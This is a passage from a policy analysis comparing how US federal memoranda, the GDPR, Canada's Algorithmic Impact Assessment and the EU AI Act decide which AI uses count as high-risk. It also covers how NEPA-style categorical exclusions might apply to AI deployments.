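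The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), but kept this structure. A use now counts as "high-impact" if an agency relies on the AI's output as "a principal basis" for a decision that has legal force or an important effect on such things as civil rights, health, or access to credit, jobs and government services. Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, including robots that could injure people, the screening of applicants for federal jobs, and decisions about federal benefits.

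An agency official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and its justification, as far as the law allows. The chief AI officer can reverse the determination at any time. An unlisted use is also high-impact if it meets the definition, so the list, unlike Annex III, doesn't limit which uses can qualify.

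The 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, changed one phrase in the presumption that listed uses are high-risk. Under M-24-10, the presumption covered any listed use that served to "control or significantly influence" an outcome, although the definition of high-risk already depended on the phrase "a principal basis". A tool that strongly influenced benefit decisions without being a principal basis for them was therefore presumed high-risk, and the agency had to justify removing it from the category. M-25-21 put "a principal basis" into the presumption as well. Read literally, the presumption now covers only tools that already meet the most disputed part of the definition, so an agency whose tool only influences decisions could conclude that it has nothing to rebut. In practice, many agencies have still recorded such cases as rebuttals.

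### Counting warning signs

European data protection law uses criteria instead of a list of uses. In 2017 the national data protection authorities, working together as the Article 29 Working Party, published nine criteria for recognising the high-risk processing that the GDPR requires organisations to assess:

- evaluation or scoring of people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
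- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- processing on a large scale
- matching or combining of datasets
- data about vulnerable people
- innovative use of technology
- processing that itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

Processing that meets two of the criteria normally needs an assessment, although one can be enough. An organisation that concludes such processing is not high-risk should record its reasons, so this design also contains a presumption of high risk.

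The criteria have equal weight, no matter how much the harms differ. A tool that ranks disability claims would meet at least three, because it scores people, those people are vulnerable, and the technology is new. A large online shop's recommendation system might well meet two, because it scores customers' tastes and does so on a large scale.

The share of deployments covered depends heavily on how many criteria the test requires. If each criterion applied to one deployment in five, independently of the others, 56% of deployments would meet at least two, 26% at least three and 9% at least four. If regulators also treated all AI as innovative technology, every deployment would start with one criterion met, and the share meeting at least two would rise to 83%. Real criteria tend to occur together, which would change these figures, but the example helps explain why commentators thought the GDPR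 guidance would cover almost every machine-learning system. A drafter who borrows this design for AI should drop any criterion that all AI meets, or require a higher count.

### One benefits tool under four wordings

Suppose a government office uses a tool that scores disability benefit claims and ranks them for a human officer, who makes the decision. Four phrases in recent American rules could determine whether the tool is high-risk. OMB uses "control or significantly influence" and "principal basis". Colorado's laws use "substantial factor" and "materially influence", and "materially influence" also appears in an exemption from the EU's list of high-risk uses.

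The answer depends on how the office uses the tool. The table gives a plausible reading of each phrase, assuming officers get through the whole queue promptly.

| Wording | Tool sorts the queue; officers never see the scores | Officers see the score, read the file and write their own reasons | Officers usually sign off the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial factor | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Control or significantly influence | Unlikely | Probably | Yes |
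| Materially influence | Unlikely | If the scores noticeably shift decisions | Yes |
| Principal basis | Unlikely | Usually not | Yes |

"Substantial factor" is the widest if it covers any output that helps with a decision and could alter it, as in Colorado's 2024 definition. A score on the officer's screen could always alter the decision, even if it seldom does. If a government used 20 such tools in the first way, 50 in the second and 30 in the third, "substantial factor" would cover 80 of the 100 and "principal basis" about 30.

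An office could test whether its tool materially influences decisions by giving two groups of officers the same 500 closed claims, one group with the tool's scores and one without. If 20 decisions differ, after allowing for ordinary disagreement between officers, the tool changes 4% of outcomes. Lawyers could argue about whether 4% is material, but in an office that handles 200,000 claims a year, it is 8,000 claims. Drafters could prevent this argument by setting a percentage in the law.

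Whether an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision depends on how the official justifies that decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, interprets the phrase in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The memorandum concerns hiring, but it covers AI that scores and ranks applicants, which is close to ranking claims. In OPM's view, a ranking is typically not a principal basis if an official reviews the underlying record, can trace each score to the applicant's own answers, and would reach the same result from the source documents. If officials in practice sign off on the output without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

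OPM's reading makes it harder to escape the duty by adding a nominal human reviewer, but it also makes the classification depend on how officers handle their workload. An officer who reads every file carefully when there are ten may start signing off the scores when there are sixty, and the tool would then become high-impact without any change to the software. A label assigned before deployment can't reflect this unless someone checks it later. OPM's model text for these determinations provides for reassessment if testing or audits show that the review isn't working as documented.

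Sorting alone can also determine what happens to a claim if there is a backlog. Suppose 250 claims arrive each week and officers can read 200. If they always start at the top of the ranking, some low-ranked claims will wait for months, and officers may never read a claim that keeps ranking below newer ones. The score alone sets the order in which officers read the claims, but it isn't a principal basis for refusing the benefit, because nobody has refused it. For someone who can't pay the rent, the delay may be as harmful as a refusal.

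The American rules can be read to treat such a delay as a decision. OPM accepts that delaying a final job offer affects a person's access to employment, and OMB counts a system that "silently declines to take an action" among the risks of AI. A drafter who wants to cover ranking tools should still name ranking and delay in the definition, because the agency running the tool has a strong incentive to look only at the final decision.

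### What American agencies did with the labels

Federal agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses provide some evidence of how such wording works in practice. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the think tank Brookings, compared the last inventory under the Biden rules with the first under the Trump rules. In 2024 agencies flagged 351 uses as affecting rights or safety, 16.5% of the total. In 2025 they flagged 445 as high-impact, 12.3% of a much larger total.

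Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as high-risk in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 are Justice Department law enforcement uses, and the 32 include tools that help sort threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

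The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had four flagged AI uses in 2024, but none of them had the high-impact label in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* One is Palantir software that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS reasoned that the tool only pulls key facts from notices and is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be true, but if the tool misreads a notice, staff may follow up the wrong case.

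Another of the four tools sorted reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 HHS wrote that the AI would recommend which reports staff should deal with first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If HHS removed the ranking from the tool, the lower label may be right, but if it removed only the sentence about ranking from the entry, the children face the same risk as before. HHS also plans a tool to do the initial scoring of essays for nursing scholarships. It did not mark this as a presumed high-impact use, so it had no presumption to rebut.

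Agencies across the government marked 110 uses as presumed high-impact but not high-impact in fact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which AI Analytics rebuilt from OMB's data file, also has 110 and counts them separately from the 445 high-impact uses. If all 445 belonged to listed categories, agencies rebutted the presumption for about a fifth of the uses they acknowledged as listed (110 out of 555). The share is higher if some of the 445 qualified only under the general definition.

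Critics blame the wording. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, said it could be hard to tell whether an output was a principal basis for a decision and much easier to tell whether it was part of the decision-making process. Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it might also cover a tool that only transcribes a claimant's interview. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies' justifications were only two sentences long, too short for outsiders to judge whether an agency was interpreting the definition faithfully.

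The fall from 16.5% to 12.3% is weak evidence for these criticisms, because much of it comes from changes in the total number of reported uses. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mainly by including research projects it had previously left out, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%. The 2024 total is also uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives roughly 2,133, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757, which would make the 351 uses flagged that year 20% of the total rather than 16.5%. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also changed the reporting rules by letting agencies report twenty common uses collectively, such as drafting documents and sorting email, which removes harmless uses from the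 total and raises the high-impact share.

Brookings' matched comparison is better evidence because it follows the same uses from one year to the next. But Brookings could match only 183 of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025 to an earlier entry. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the new wording, because the administration changed between the two inventories, some of the tools may have changed, and the new list drops several uses named in the old one, such as measuring emotions and detecting cheating by students. The definition included "a principal basis" in both years, so some of the 32 downgrades may correct labels that were too cautious in 2024.

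The comparison also cannot show whether any label was right, because agencies describe their own systems. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the AI that the Department of Government Efficiency used. Some agencies also removed high-impact labels around April 2026, when the safeguards became compulsory. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers could give reviewers the same 200 descriptions of AI uses, have half of the reviewers apply the 2024 rules and the other half the 2025 rules, and count how many uses each group flags.

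### Choosing a design

A closed list is the most predictable of the three designs. A developer can read Annex III before writing any code, and every customer will get much the same answer about whether a tool is high-risk, which matters when a thousand employers buy the same hiring tool. The American presumption gives less consistent results. The Department of Veterans Affairs labels 59% of its AI uses high-impact and HHS labels fewer than 1%, although both do a lot of health care work. Their tools may differ, but a gap that large suggests they also interpret the definition differently.

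A general definition or a set of criteria handles new uses better than a closed list, because it can apply to a use as soon as someone invents it. Home insurance will stay outside Annex III until the Commission adds it. Legislators who choose a closed list therefore need a fast way to extend it, and the EU's arrangement is fast only within the eight areas.

Deployers and developers can game all three approaches. Under a closed list, they can describe a system's purpose so that it falls just outside an entry. Under a criteria count, they can dispute what "large scale" means. Under the American presumption, an agency decides whether its own system is high-risk, but it has to give a written reason that outsiders can challenge. Journalists could question HHS's downgrades because HHS had to explain them, while a developer that decides its product isn't on a closed list may leave no public record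 of that decision.

These points favour a presumption that depends only on the subject of the use, such as "deciding or ranking claims for benefits". The tool's degree of influence would matter only in rebuttal, where the deployer would have to explain why it is low and give evidence, such as how often officers depart from the score. M-24-10 came closer to this than its replacement, although its presumption still required significant influence. For unlisted uses, the law could add a short list of criteria and require a use to meet a high number of them.

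Such a rule would cover more harmless tools at first, and supporters of lighter duties can fairly object that every rebuttal takes time. A reason that includes real figures takes longer to write than two sentences, but it should take far less work than a full assessment. A deployer that already tracks how officers use its tool will have most of the figures.

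## Scoring a deployment with a questionnaire: Canada's four impact levels

A list puts every use of the same kind in the same tier, even though one benefits tool may delay a payment by a day and another may end it permanently. A scored questionnaire can place those two tools in different tiers. The deployer answers the same questions about every system, each answer earns points, and the total determines the tier. Canada's federal government has used this method since 2019, when its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect.

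The directive covers technology that federal departments use to assist or replace an official's judgment in decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests. It can therefore cover a tool that only ranks claims. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it may also cover an AI agent that delegates tasks or makes transactions. The directive does not apply to private companies. A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final results. It must do a new assessment if it later modifies the system significantly, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

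The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, is responsible for the directive, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire. Secretariat officials call the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest revision of the directive to 24 June 2025. The questionnaire was revised at the same time to include more detailed questions about algorithms and impacts and more room for explanations.

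### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The last column below gives invented scores for an office that uses AI to score and rank disability claims.

| Risk group | Questions | Maximum points | Disability tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
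| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| **Raw score** | **65** | **169** | **91** |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. The impact questions include whether the system decides alone, whether anyone can reverse the decision, and how badly it could affect people's rights, health or finances. Eight of them have four possible answers, ranging, for example, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The data questions include whether the system uses personal information, how secret the data are, and whether it connects to other IT systems.

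The disability tool scored 91 points, 54% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. Mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, can affect the level only if a department earns at least 80% of those points, in which case it deducts 15% from its raw score.

The next table shows the bands and the main duties at each level. The duties come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). This is a draft of the amendments adopted in June 2025, so the final wording may differ.

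| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice with a link to the explanation | Notice with a link to the explanation |
| Explanation | General account of the system | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal |
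| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff can override it | System may decide alone; staff can override it | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and an assistant deputy minister runs the programme that uses the system. At every impact level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor the system, and tell people how to challenge a decision. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* imposed fewer duties at the lower levels, with no notice required at level I and no special approval below level III.

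### Four promises and a lower level

Suppose the disability office has 58 of 77 mitigation points at the design stage, or 75%. Its team reviews its "no" answers and changes four to "yes". The office now says it will log each time staff override the tool, keep an up-to-date record of changes to the model, collect feedback from the officers who use it, and train them about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If each answer is worth one point, the office now has 62 points, or 80.5%.

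The office can now deduct 15% of its 91 risk points. This leaves 77.35 points, or 46%, and moves the tool from level III to level II. With only three of the promises, the tool would have earned 79% of the mitigation points and stayed at level III. The office's answers about risk have not changed, and a wrong refusal would do claimants the same harm. But the tool may now refuse claims without a human making the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it.

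The deduction matters most for the riskiest systems. Any raw score from 76% to 88%, about half of the level IV range, can fall to level III, where systems need one expert reviewer instead of two and do not have to go to the Treasury Board. A raw score from 51% to about 58%, roughly a third of the level III range, can fall to level II.

A department can qualify without the most relevant safeguards. The consultation questions are worth 10 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 out of 77, or 87%. The answers also don't have to show that a safeguard works. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes a classroom study in which a student tried an earlier version of the questionnaire and objected that many mitigation questions concerned only whether a procedure existed. The department could write the procedure itself, with no minimum standard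 for what it contained.

The second assessment, before launch, provides some protection. Many questions change from "Will you" to "Have you", so a department that has dropped a promise must either admit it or give a false answer. But the same department answers both times, and by then it may have built a system that decides without a human. If answering truthfully puts the system back at level III, the department has to redesign it just before launch. A few questions still concern intentions, such as whether the team will regularly retrain the model or review its rules.

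### What happened to promises in environmental law

US agencies face a similar choice under NEPA. Suppose an EA shows that building a bridge would send silt into a salmon stream during spawning. The agency can promise to build only outside the spawning season and to trap the sediment. If these measures would make the effect insignificant, the agency can issue a mitigated finding of no significant impact and avoid writing a full EIS.

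The Council on Environmental Quality at first discouraged this. In 1981 it told agencies to rely on mitigation in such a finding only if a law or regulation required the measures or the original proposal included them. Courts were more permissive, and in 2011 the Council accepted the practice, while advising agencies to promise only measures they had the authority to carry out and expected to have the money for, and to monitor the results. Its 2024 regulations required a monitoring and compliance plan for these promises, but the Council removed that requirement along with the rest of its regulations in 2025.

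No national record shows how often agencies kept the promises behind these findings. The evidence is better for wetlands, where a developer who fills one under a federal permit often has to restore or create another. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the research in 2001 and concluded that developers often did not carry out the required projects or failed to meet the permit conditions. An agency could enforce those conditions, so a "yes" on a questionnaire is unlikely to lead to better compliance.

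The mitigated finding also has an advantage over the Canadian deduction, because the agency has to connect each promise to a particular harm. Trapping sediment protects the salmon, but keeping a log of overrides does little for a claimant whose file no officer reads. In Canada, a safeguard earns points towards the same total whether or not it addresses a particular harm.

There is still a good argument for rewarding promised safeguards. If safeguards could never lower the tier, a department would have less reason to add any beyond those the tier requires, and adding them is cheapest during design. A drafter could keep the incentive by letting the raw score set the tier until someone outside the project team confirms that the safeguards are in place and reduce the harms in question. The lower tier would then apply for as long as the deployer kept using them. Deployers would have to plan for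 the heavier duties until that confirmation, but they could count on relief if the safeguards worked.

### Weights and the problem of averaging

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Canadian designers for setting the 80% and 15% figures without evidence and for not explaining why some questions carry more points than others. The current weights seem hard to defend. Data questions are worth up to 55 points and impact questions up to 52, so details about how a department handles information can count for slightly more than everything the system might do to people.

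Because the questionnaire adds up points, a system with one severe risk can also get a low total if its other scores are low. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%. That would put it at level II, where no human has to make the final decision. A real system would pick up other points, but it would need about two-thirds of the points outside the impact group to reach level IV.

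This conflicts with the directive's description of the levels. In the 2024 draft, level IV is for decisions likely to have very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts on "some or all" of a list that includes rights, health and economic interests. By that description, a system likely to ruin people's health permanently belongs at level IV even if it does no other harm, but the arithmetic could place it at level II.

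Letting one severe answer set a minimum level would fix this. *ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli et al., 2026) uses such a rule in a tool that scores the policies of education technology products. The tool combines five dimensions into a score out of 100, and one of them, children's autonomy, has a weight of 15%. A product with no points for autonomy could still score 85 if it got full marks for everything else. But if the tool detects a design that manipulates children, it rates the product non-compliant whatever the total.

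But under this rule, a single mistaken answer can also put a harmless system in a high tier. If assessors wrongly chose the worst answer 3% of the time on each question, independently, applying the rule to all eight Canadian impact questions that have four possible answers would put about 22% of harmless systems in a high tier. Applying it only to the questions on rights, health and reversibility would cut that to about 9%. The rule would also give departments a strong reason to choose "high" instead of "very high" on those questions, so reviewers should check those answers most carefully.

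### Who fills in the form

Departments score their own systems, and the Secretariat makes the scores less reliable by telling teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that hasn't investigated its system can therefore end up in a lower tier than one that has investigated and found problems. An unknown answer should get at least the middle score until the department finds out the answer.

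The online form makes it easy to see how answers affect the result. An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the scores and invites departments to use it as many times as they need. One student in Johnson and Heidari's study wanted more of this feedback, including a way to see which alternative choices would lower the score. That would help a conscientious team find a safer design, but it would also help a less careful team lower its score by changing only its answers.

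Peer reviewers could catch some of these errors, since the 2024 draft tells them to examine the questionnaire as well as the system. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that review starts at level II, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to reach level I also avoids the reviewer most likely to notice the error. The Secretariat could have outside experts re-score a random sample of level I systems, which would cost much less than reviewing all of them.

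Honest assessors can disagree too. Suppose different teams assessing the disability tool would give it 91 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6. About one team in seven would score it below 85 points and place it at level II even without a deduction for mitigation. The true spread could be smaller or larger. According to the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has written a guide to make answers more consistent, but the best test of consistency would be to give several teams the same system and compare their levels.

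Changes to the questionnaire are another source of inconsistency. Two of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concern tools that help staff prioritise work on employment insurance claims. One tool was placed at level I with a raw score of 30 points, while the other was placed at level II with 27. The departments probably used versions with different maximum scores. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. A system with 33 points would have been at level II on that version, with 26% of the maximum score. Today it would be at level I, with 20%, unless the new questions added to its score.

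### What the score is good for

Even an imperfect questionnaire has advantages over a phrase such as "principal basis". Every department answers the same questions, so an outsider can compare two systems answer by answer. A critic who thinks a level is too low can point to the answer that looks wrong and check whether correcting it would change the level. That is difficult when an agency has published only a two-sentence justification. Most of the 106 questions are multiple choice, so a team that knows its system can answer them much faster than it could write a long report.

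Speed also makes the record less detailed. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the assessment of a tool that sorts Canadian visa applications and found that only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long explanation. As a result, the published document contained little about how the department used the tool or whom it affected. Someone refused a visa could learn the tool's score without learning much about its role in the decision.

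Filling in the form may also change how people think about a system. In Johnson and Heidari's study, 38 students worked in small teams, each using one of three questionnaires to assess an imaginary video chatbot or a version of it that interviewed job applicants. Nineteen students changed their rating of how concerned they were about such AI, and 15 of them became more concerned. Students who used the Canadian form had the largest average rise in how much responsibility they assigned to machine-learning experts, 0.42 points on a five-point scale. The study was a single 80-minute class with no statistical tests, and the students had no real product to launch, so it is only weak evidence about what a department under pressure would do.

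A drafter can combine a score with a list. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* contain one list of systems that always need an assessment, another of systems that never do, and a screening procedure. Under that arrangement, a child-neglect tool could go to a full assessment whatever its score, and an office would not have to answer 106 questions about a tool that sorts meeting-room bookings.

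## Choosing which categories to exclude

A list of systems that never need an assessment saves the most work when it covers the most common uses. But a mistake about one of these uses can last for years, because nobody is required to examine an excluded system closely. American agencies have been writing such lists since the late 1970s and now have more than 2,000 categorical exclusions. Their procedure is a reasonable starting point for AI, but it has weaknesses that a drafter should not copy.

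### How an agency creates an exclusion

The head of the Council on Environmental Quality sent agencies new advice on exclusions in April 2026. *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (Scarlett, 2026) describes a procedure. Suppose, for example, that an agency that manages public land approves dozens of buried internet cables a year and writes an environmental assessment (EA) for each one.

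The agency first defines the class in plain language, with limits that its staff can check, such as "cables under 20 miles long, buried beside an existing road". It then compiles evidence, often from old EAs, that such cables normally have no significant effect. If 57 of 60 EAs found no significant effect, the agency looks for what the other three have in common. If all three cables crossed wetlands, it can leave cables that cross wetlands out of the class. If some of the 57 relied on a promise to dig outside the nesting season, the exclusion should include the same restriction.

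An agency can also rely on a similar exclusion at another agency, on published research, or on experts whose experience it describes. The amount of evidence should match the likely effects, so a few sentences may be enough for something like repainting an office.

Next, the agency sends the draft and the evidence to the Council, which typically takes 30 days to review them. The agency then announces the exclusion in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and says where people can read the evidence. It doesn't have to invite public comment.

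Agencies' procedures also describe extraordinary circumstances, such as the presence of an endangered species or a historic site. Staff check for these each time they want to use the exclusion. If a cable's route passes a burial ground, the agency may still be able to exclude the project by concluding that the cable would do no significant harm or by moving the route. It should briefly record its reasons. If it can do neither, it has to write an EA or a full EIS.

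Later, the agency can widen, clarify or remove the exclusion. Scarlett sets no timetable for checking whether it still makes sense. The Council's previous guidance, from 2010, recommended a review at least every seven years, and the regulations then in force required agencies to publish new exclusions for public comment. The federal rules no longer include either safeguard, although an agency can still ask for comments.

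The evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Scarlett interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not", without giving a percentage. A class in which one project in five did serious harm might qualify, and the public would then depend on staff to notice the extraordinary circumstances. EAs are also forecasts, so sixty EAs that predict no significant effect show only that officials expected none. Agencies don't have to check the projects' actual effects afterward.

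Adopting another agency's exclusion is quicker. Under the 2023 amendments, an agency finds a suitable exclusion, consults the agency that wrote it, tells the public which exclusion it plans to use, and documents the adoption. It does not have to consult the Council. Scarlett warns agencies against requiring public comment at this stage, arguing that it would interfere with Congress's wish to encourage adoption.

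This spares agencies from proving the same thing twice, but an adopted exclusion can stay in effect after the original is withdrawn. If the first agency withdraws its exclusion for cables because trenches have been silting up streams, the second may keep using the old text as long as it judges that the reasons for the exclusion are still valid.

### How much work exclusions do

In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) analysed 31,508 energy-related American environmental reviews for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, and found that 91% ended in an exclusion. An exclusion takes days or weeks, whereas for low-carbon projects the median EA took 10 months and the median EIS took 33.

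Agencies also seem to give larger projects more review. Solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get an EA or an EIS. The data include some exclusions for solar plants of more than 500 megawatts, but these were for things like transmission approvals and minor changes rather than for building the plants.

The 91% figure mostly reflects two agencies, which account for almost 98% of the sample, rather than the federal government as a whole. The Department of Energy excluded 96% of its 19,370 reviews, and the Bureau of Land Management excluded 87% of its 11,375. They are the only agencies whose environmental assessments and exclusions are substantially complete in the dataset. Coverage is thin for the Army Corps of Engineers, the Forest Service and the regulator that approves gas pipelines. About 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, and most of those projects are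 missing from the dataset because they need no federal review.

The figure also counts federal actions rather than projects built. Many of the excluded actions were research grants or administrative tasks, and a few large projects can matter more than thousands of these. Zapatka and Landau add that one cannot tell from the number of exclusions whether agencies were right to use them.

That last gap matters because the excluded group is large. If only 1% of the excluded actions caused serious harm, that would be about 287 actions, compared with roughly 2,800 that received an EA or an EIS. An AI regulator that excludes nine in ten deployments should therefore spend some of the money it saves on checking the excluded deployments.

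### Exclusions without a record

Legislatures can create exclusions without gathering any evidence. In 2005 Congress excluded five kinds of oil and gas activity on federal land from further study. One of these exclusions covers wells that disturb less than five acres, if the disturbance on the whole lease stays within 150 acres and the site was studied in an earlier document.

The limits in this exclusion are sensible, and the 150-acre cap stops a company from drilling dozens of small wells side by side. But Congress published no study showing that five acres was the right figure, and only Congress can change it. The Bureau of Land Management also decided at first it did not have to check for extraordinary circumstances. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the Bureau had used the five exclusions for about 6,100 of some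 22,000 drilling permits over three years, and had often broken the law or its own guidance.

There is still a case for exclusions written by legislatures. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote them, and a legislature may reasonably decide that some harm is worth accepting for cheaper energy or faster broadband. A legislature can also act in months when an agency would spend years collecting EAs. These arguments are more convincing when the legislature openly accepts a harm than when it claims without evidence that there is none.

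An agency's own exclusion can have the same problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio masts and satellites, and its 1986 rules excluded everything it approves except a short list of cases, such as masts in wilderness areas or on floodplains. Companies normally check their own projects against the list.

The FCC's exclusion dates from 1986, when hardly anyone was planning to launch satellites by the thousand. In November 2022 the GAO found that the FCC had not sufficiently documented its decision to apply the exclusion to large constellations. It recommended that the FCC examine whether the exclusion should cover them and review it regularly, and the FCC agreed. A month later the FCC approved 7,500 satellites for SpaceX's second-generation Starlink network without an environmental assessment. Astronomers had complained that the satellites would spoil their observations,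 and scientists were studying what burning satellites leave behind in the upper atmosphere.

A federal appeals court upheld the Starlink approval in 2024, so the critics have not shown that the FCC broke the law. But they have a good argument that an exclusion written for a few satellites is not evidence about the effects of thousands. In 2019, the same court struck down an FCC order that exempted most small 5G antennas from review, because the FCC had not justified its view that the harm would be negligible when companies planned to install hundreds of thousands of them.

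Regulators could make the same mistake with AI. A class of deployments that was harmless when they excluded it can grow a thousandfold or gain new abilities and still fit the wording of the exclusion.

### What AI rules already exclude

US agencies may report twenty common AI uses together in one agency-wide entry, which works somewhat like a categorical exclusion. These uses include drafting documents, sorting email, scheduling internal meetings, generating code, planning travel routes and unlocking phones with facial recognition. Agencies must still report a use individually if they determine that it is high-impact, much as a categorically excluded action can still need review in extraordinary circumstances.

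OMB says the list is needed because reporting every use of off-the-shelf products separately would be impracticable. That is a good reason to simplify reporting, but common uses can still do harm. Few of the items have limits. One covers transcribing or summarising "a virtual meeting or interview", with no stated limit on the interview's purpose. Another covers prioritising incoming email, which could include newsletters or pleas from people whose benefits have stopped. If an official doesn't recognise that prioritising those pleas is high-impact, the use is reported only in the collective entry.

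Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act has more detailed limits. It lets a developer take a system out of the high-risk tier even though its use is on the Annex III list. The system must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
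- do preparatory work for an assessment

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or reliability. A tool that scores disability claimants this way would therefore stay in the high-risk tier, even if it played only a small part in the decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw fine distinctions about which software is exempt. Software can sort visa documents into fixed folders and remain exempt, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". It can also correct the grammar of a finished decision, as long as it doesn't add a reason. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions may qualify for the exemption unless it also evaluates the recruiters, because that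 is profiling.

A developer that meets one of the conditions does not have to show separately that its system is safe. The European Commission tries to compensate by reading the conditions narrowly and refusing the exemption to any system that materially influences a decision. Still, the AI Act has no general equivalent of extraordinary circumstances. The bar on exempting systems that profile people is simple to apply, but it doesn't cover a harmful system that doesn't evaluate people.

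A developer that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning beforehand and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The European Union kept it in the July 2026 amendments, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the form no longer includes the list of countries where the system is available or the short summary of why the developer doesn't consider the system high-risk.

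The form still names the condition that the developer relies on, so a journalist can find out that a company calls its tool "preparatory", but not the company's reasons. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning, and they can fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Entries for migration, asylum and law enforcement are in a non-public section of the database. Developers have to document their reasoning anyway, so removing the summary saved each of them perhaps a paragraph of writing, but it took away the part of the entry that outsiders most needed.

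Data protection law also has exclusions. The GDPR allows each national authority to publish a list of data processing that needs no assessment. The French authority, the CNIL, listed twelve kinds of processing in 2019. One is personnel management at organisations with fewer than 250 employees, unless it involves profiling. Another is the patient records of a doctor who practises alone. These entries are closer than OMB's list to a good American exclusion because each is limited to certain users and purposes. A hospital, for example, can't use the exclusion for a doctor who practises alone.

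The US government also exempts pilots. Under M-25-21, the 2025 memorandum on federal AI use, an agency can run a pilot without the usual safeguards for high-impact uses if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. Pilots still appear in the yearly inventory, but OMB requires answers about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that agencies have fully deployed.

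One reason to exempt pilots from assessment is that an assessment written before any trial will be mostly guesswork, and a small trial can supply the facts. But a pilot may be dangerous because nobody has tried the system before, so the exemption is easiest to defend when the pilot can't do lasting harm. An agency could test a new benefits tool on 500 closed claims, or alongside officers who never see its output, and learn a good deal without affecting anyone. If the agency wants the tool to influence live claims, a drafter could still exempt the pilot, provided it has a maximum number of claimants, a fixed end date and a person who reconsiders every refusal.

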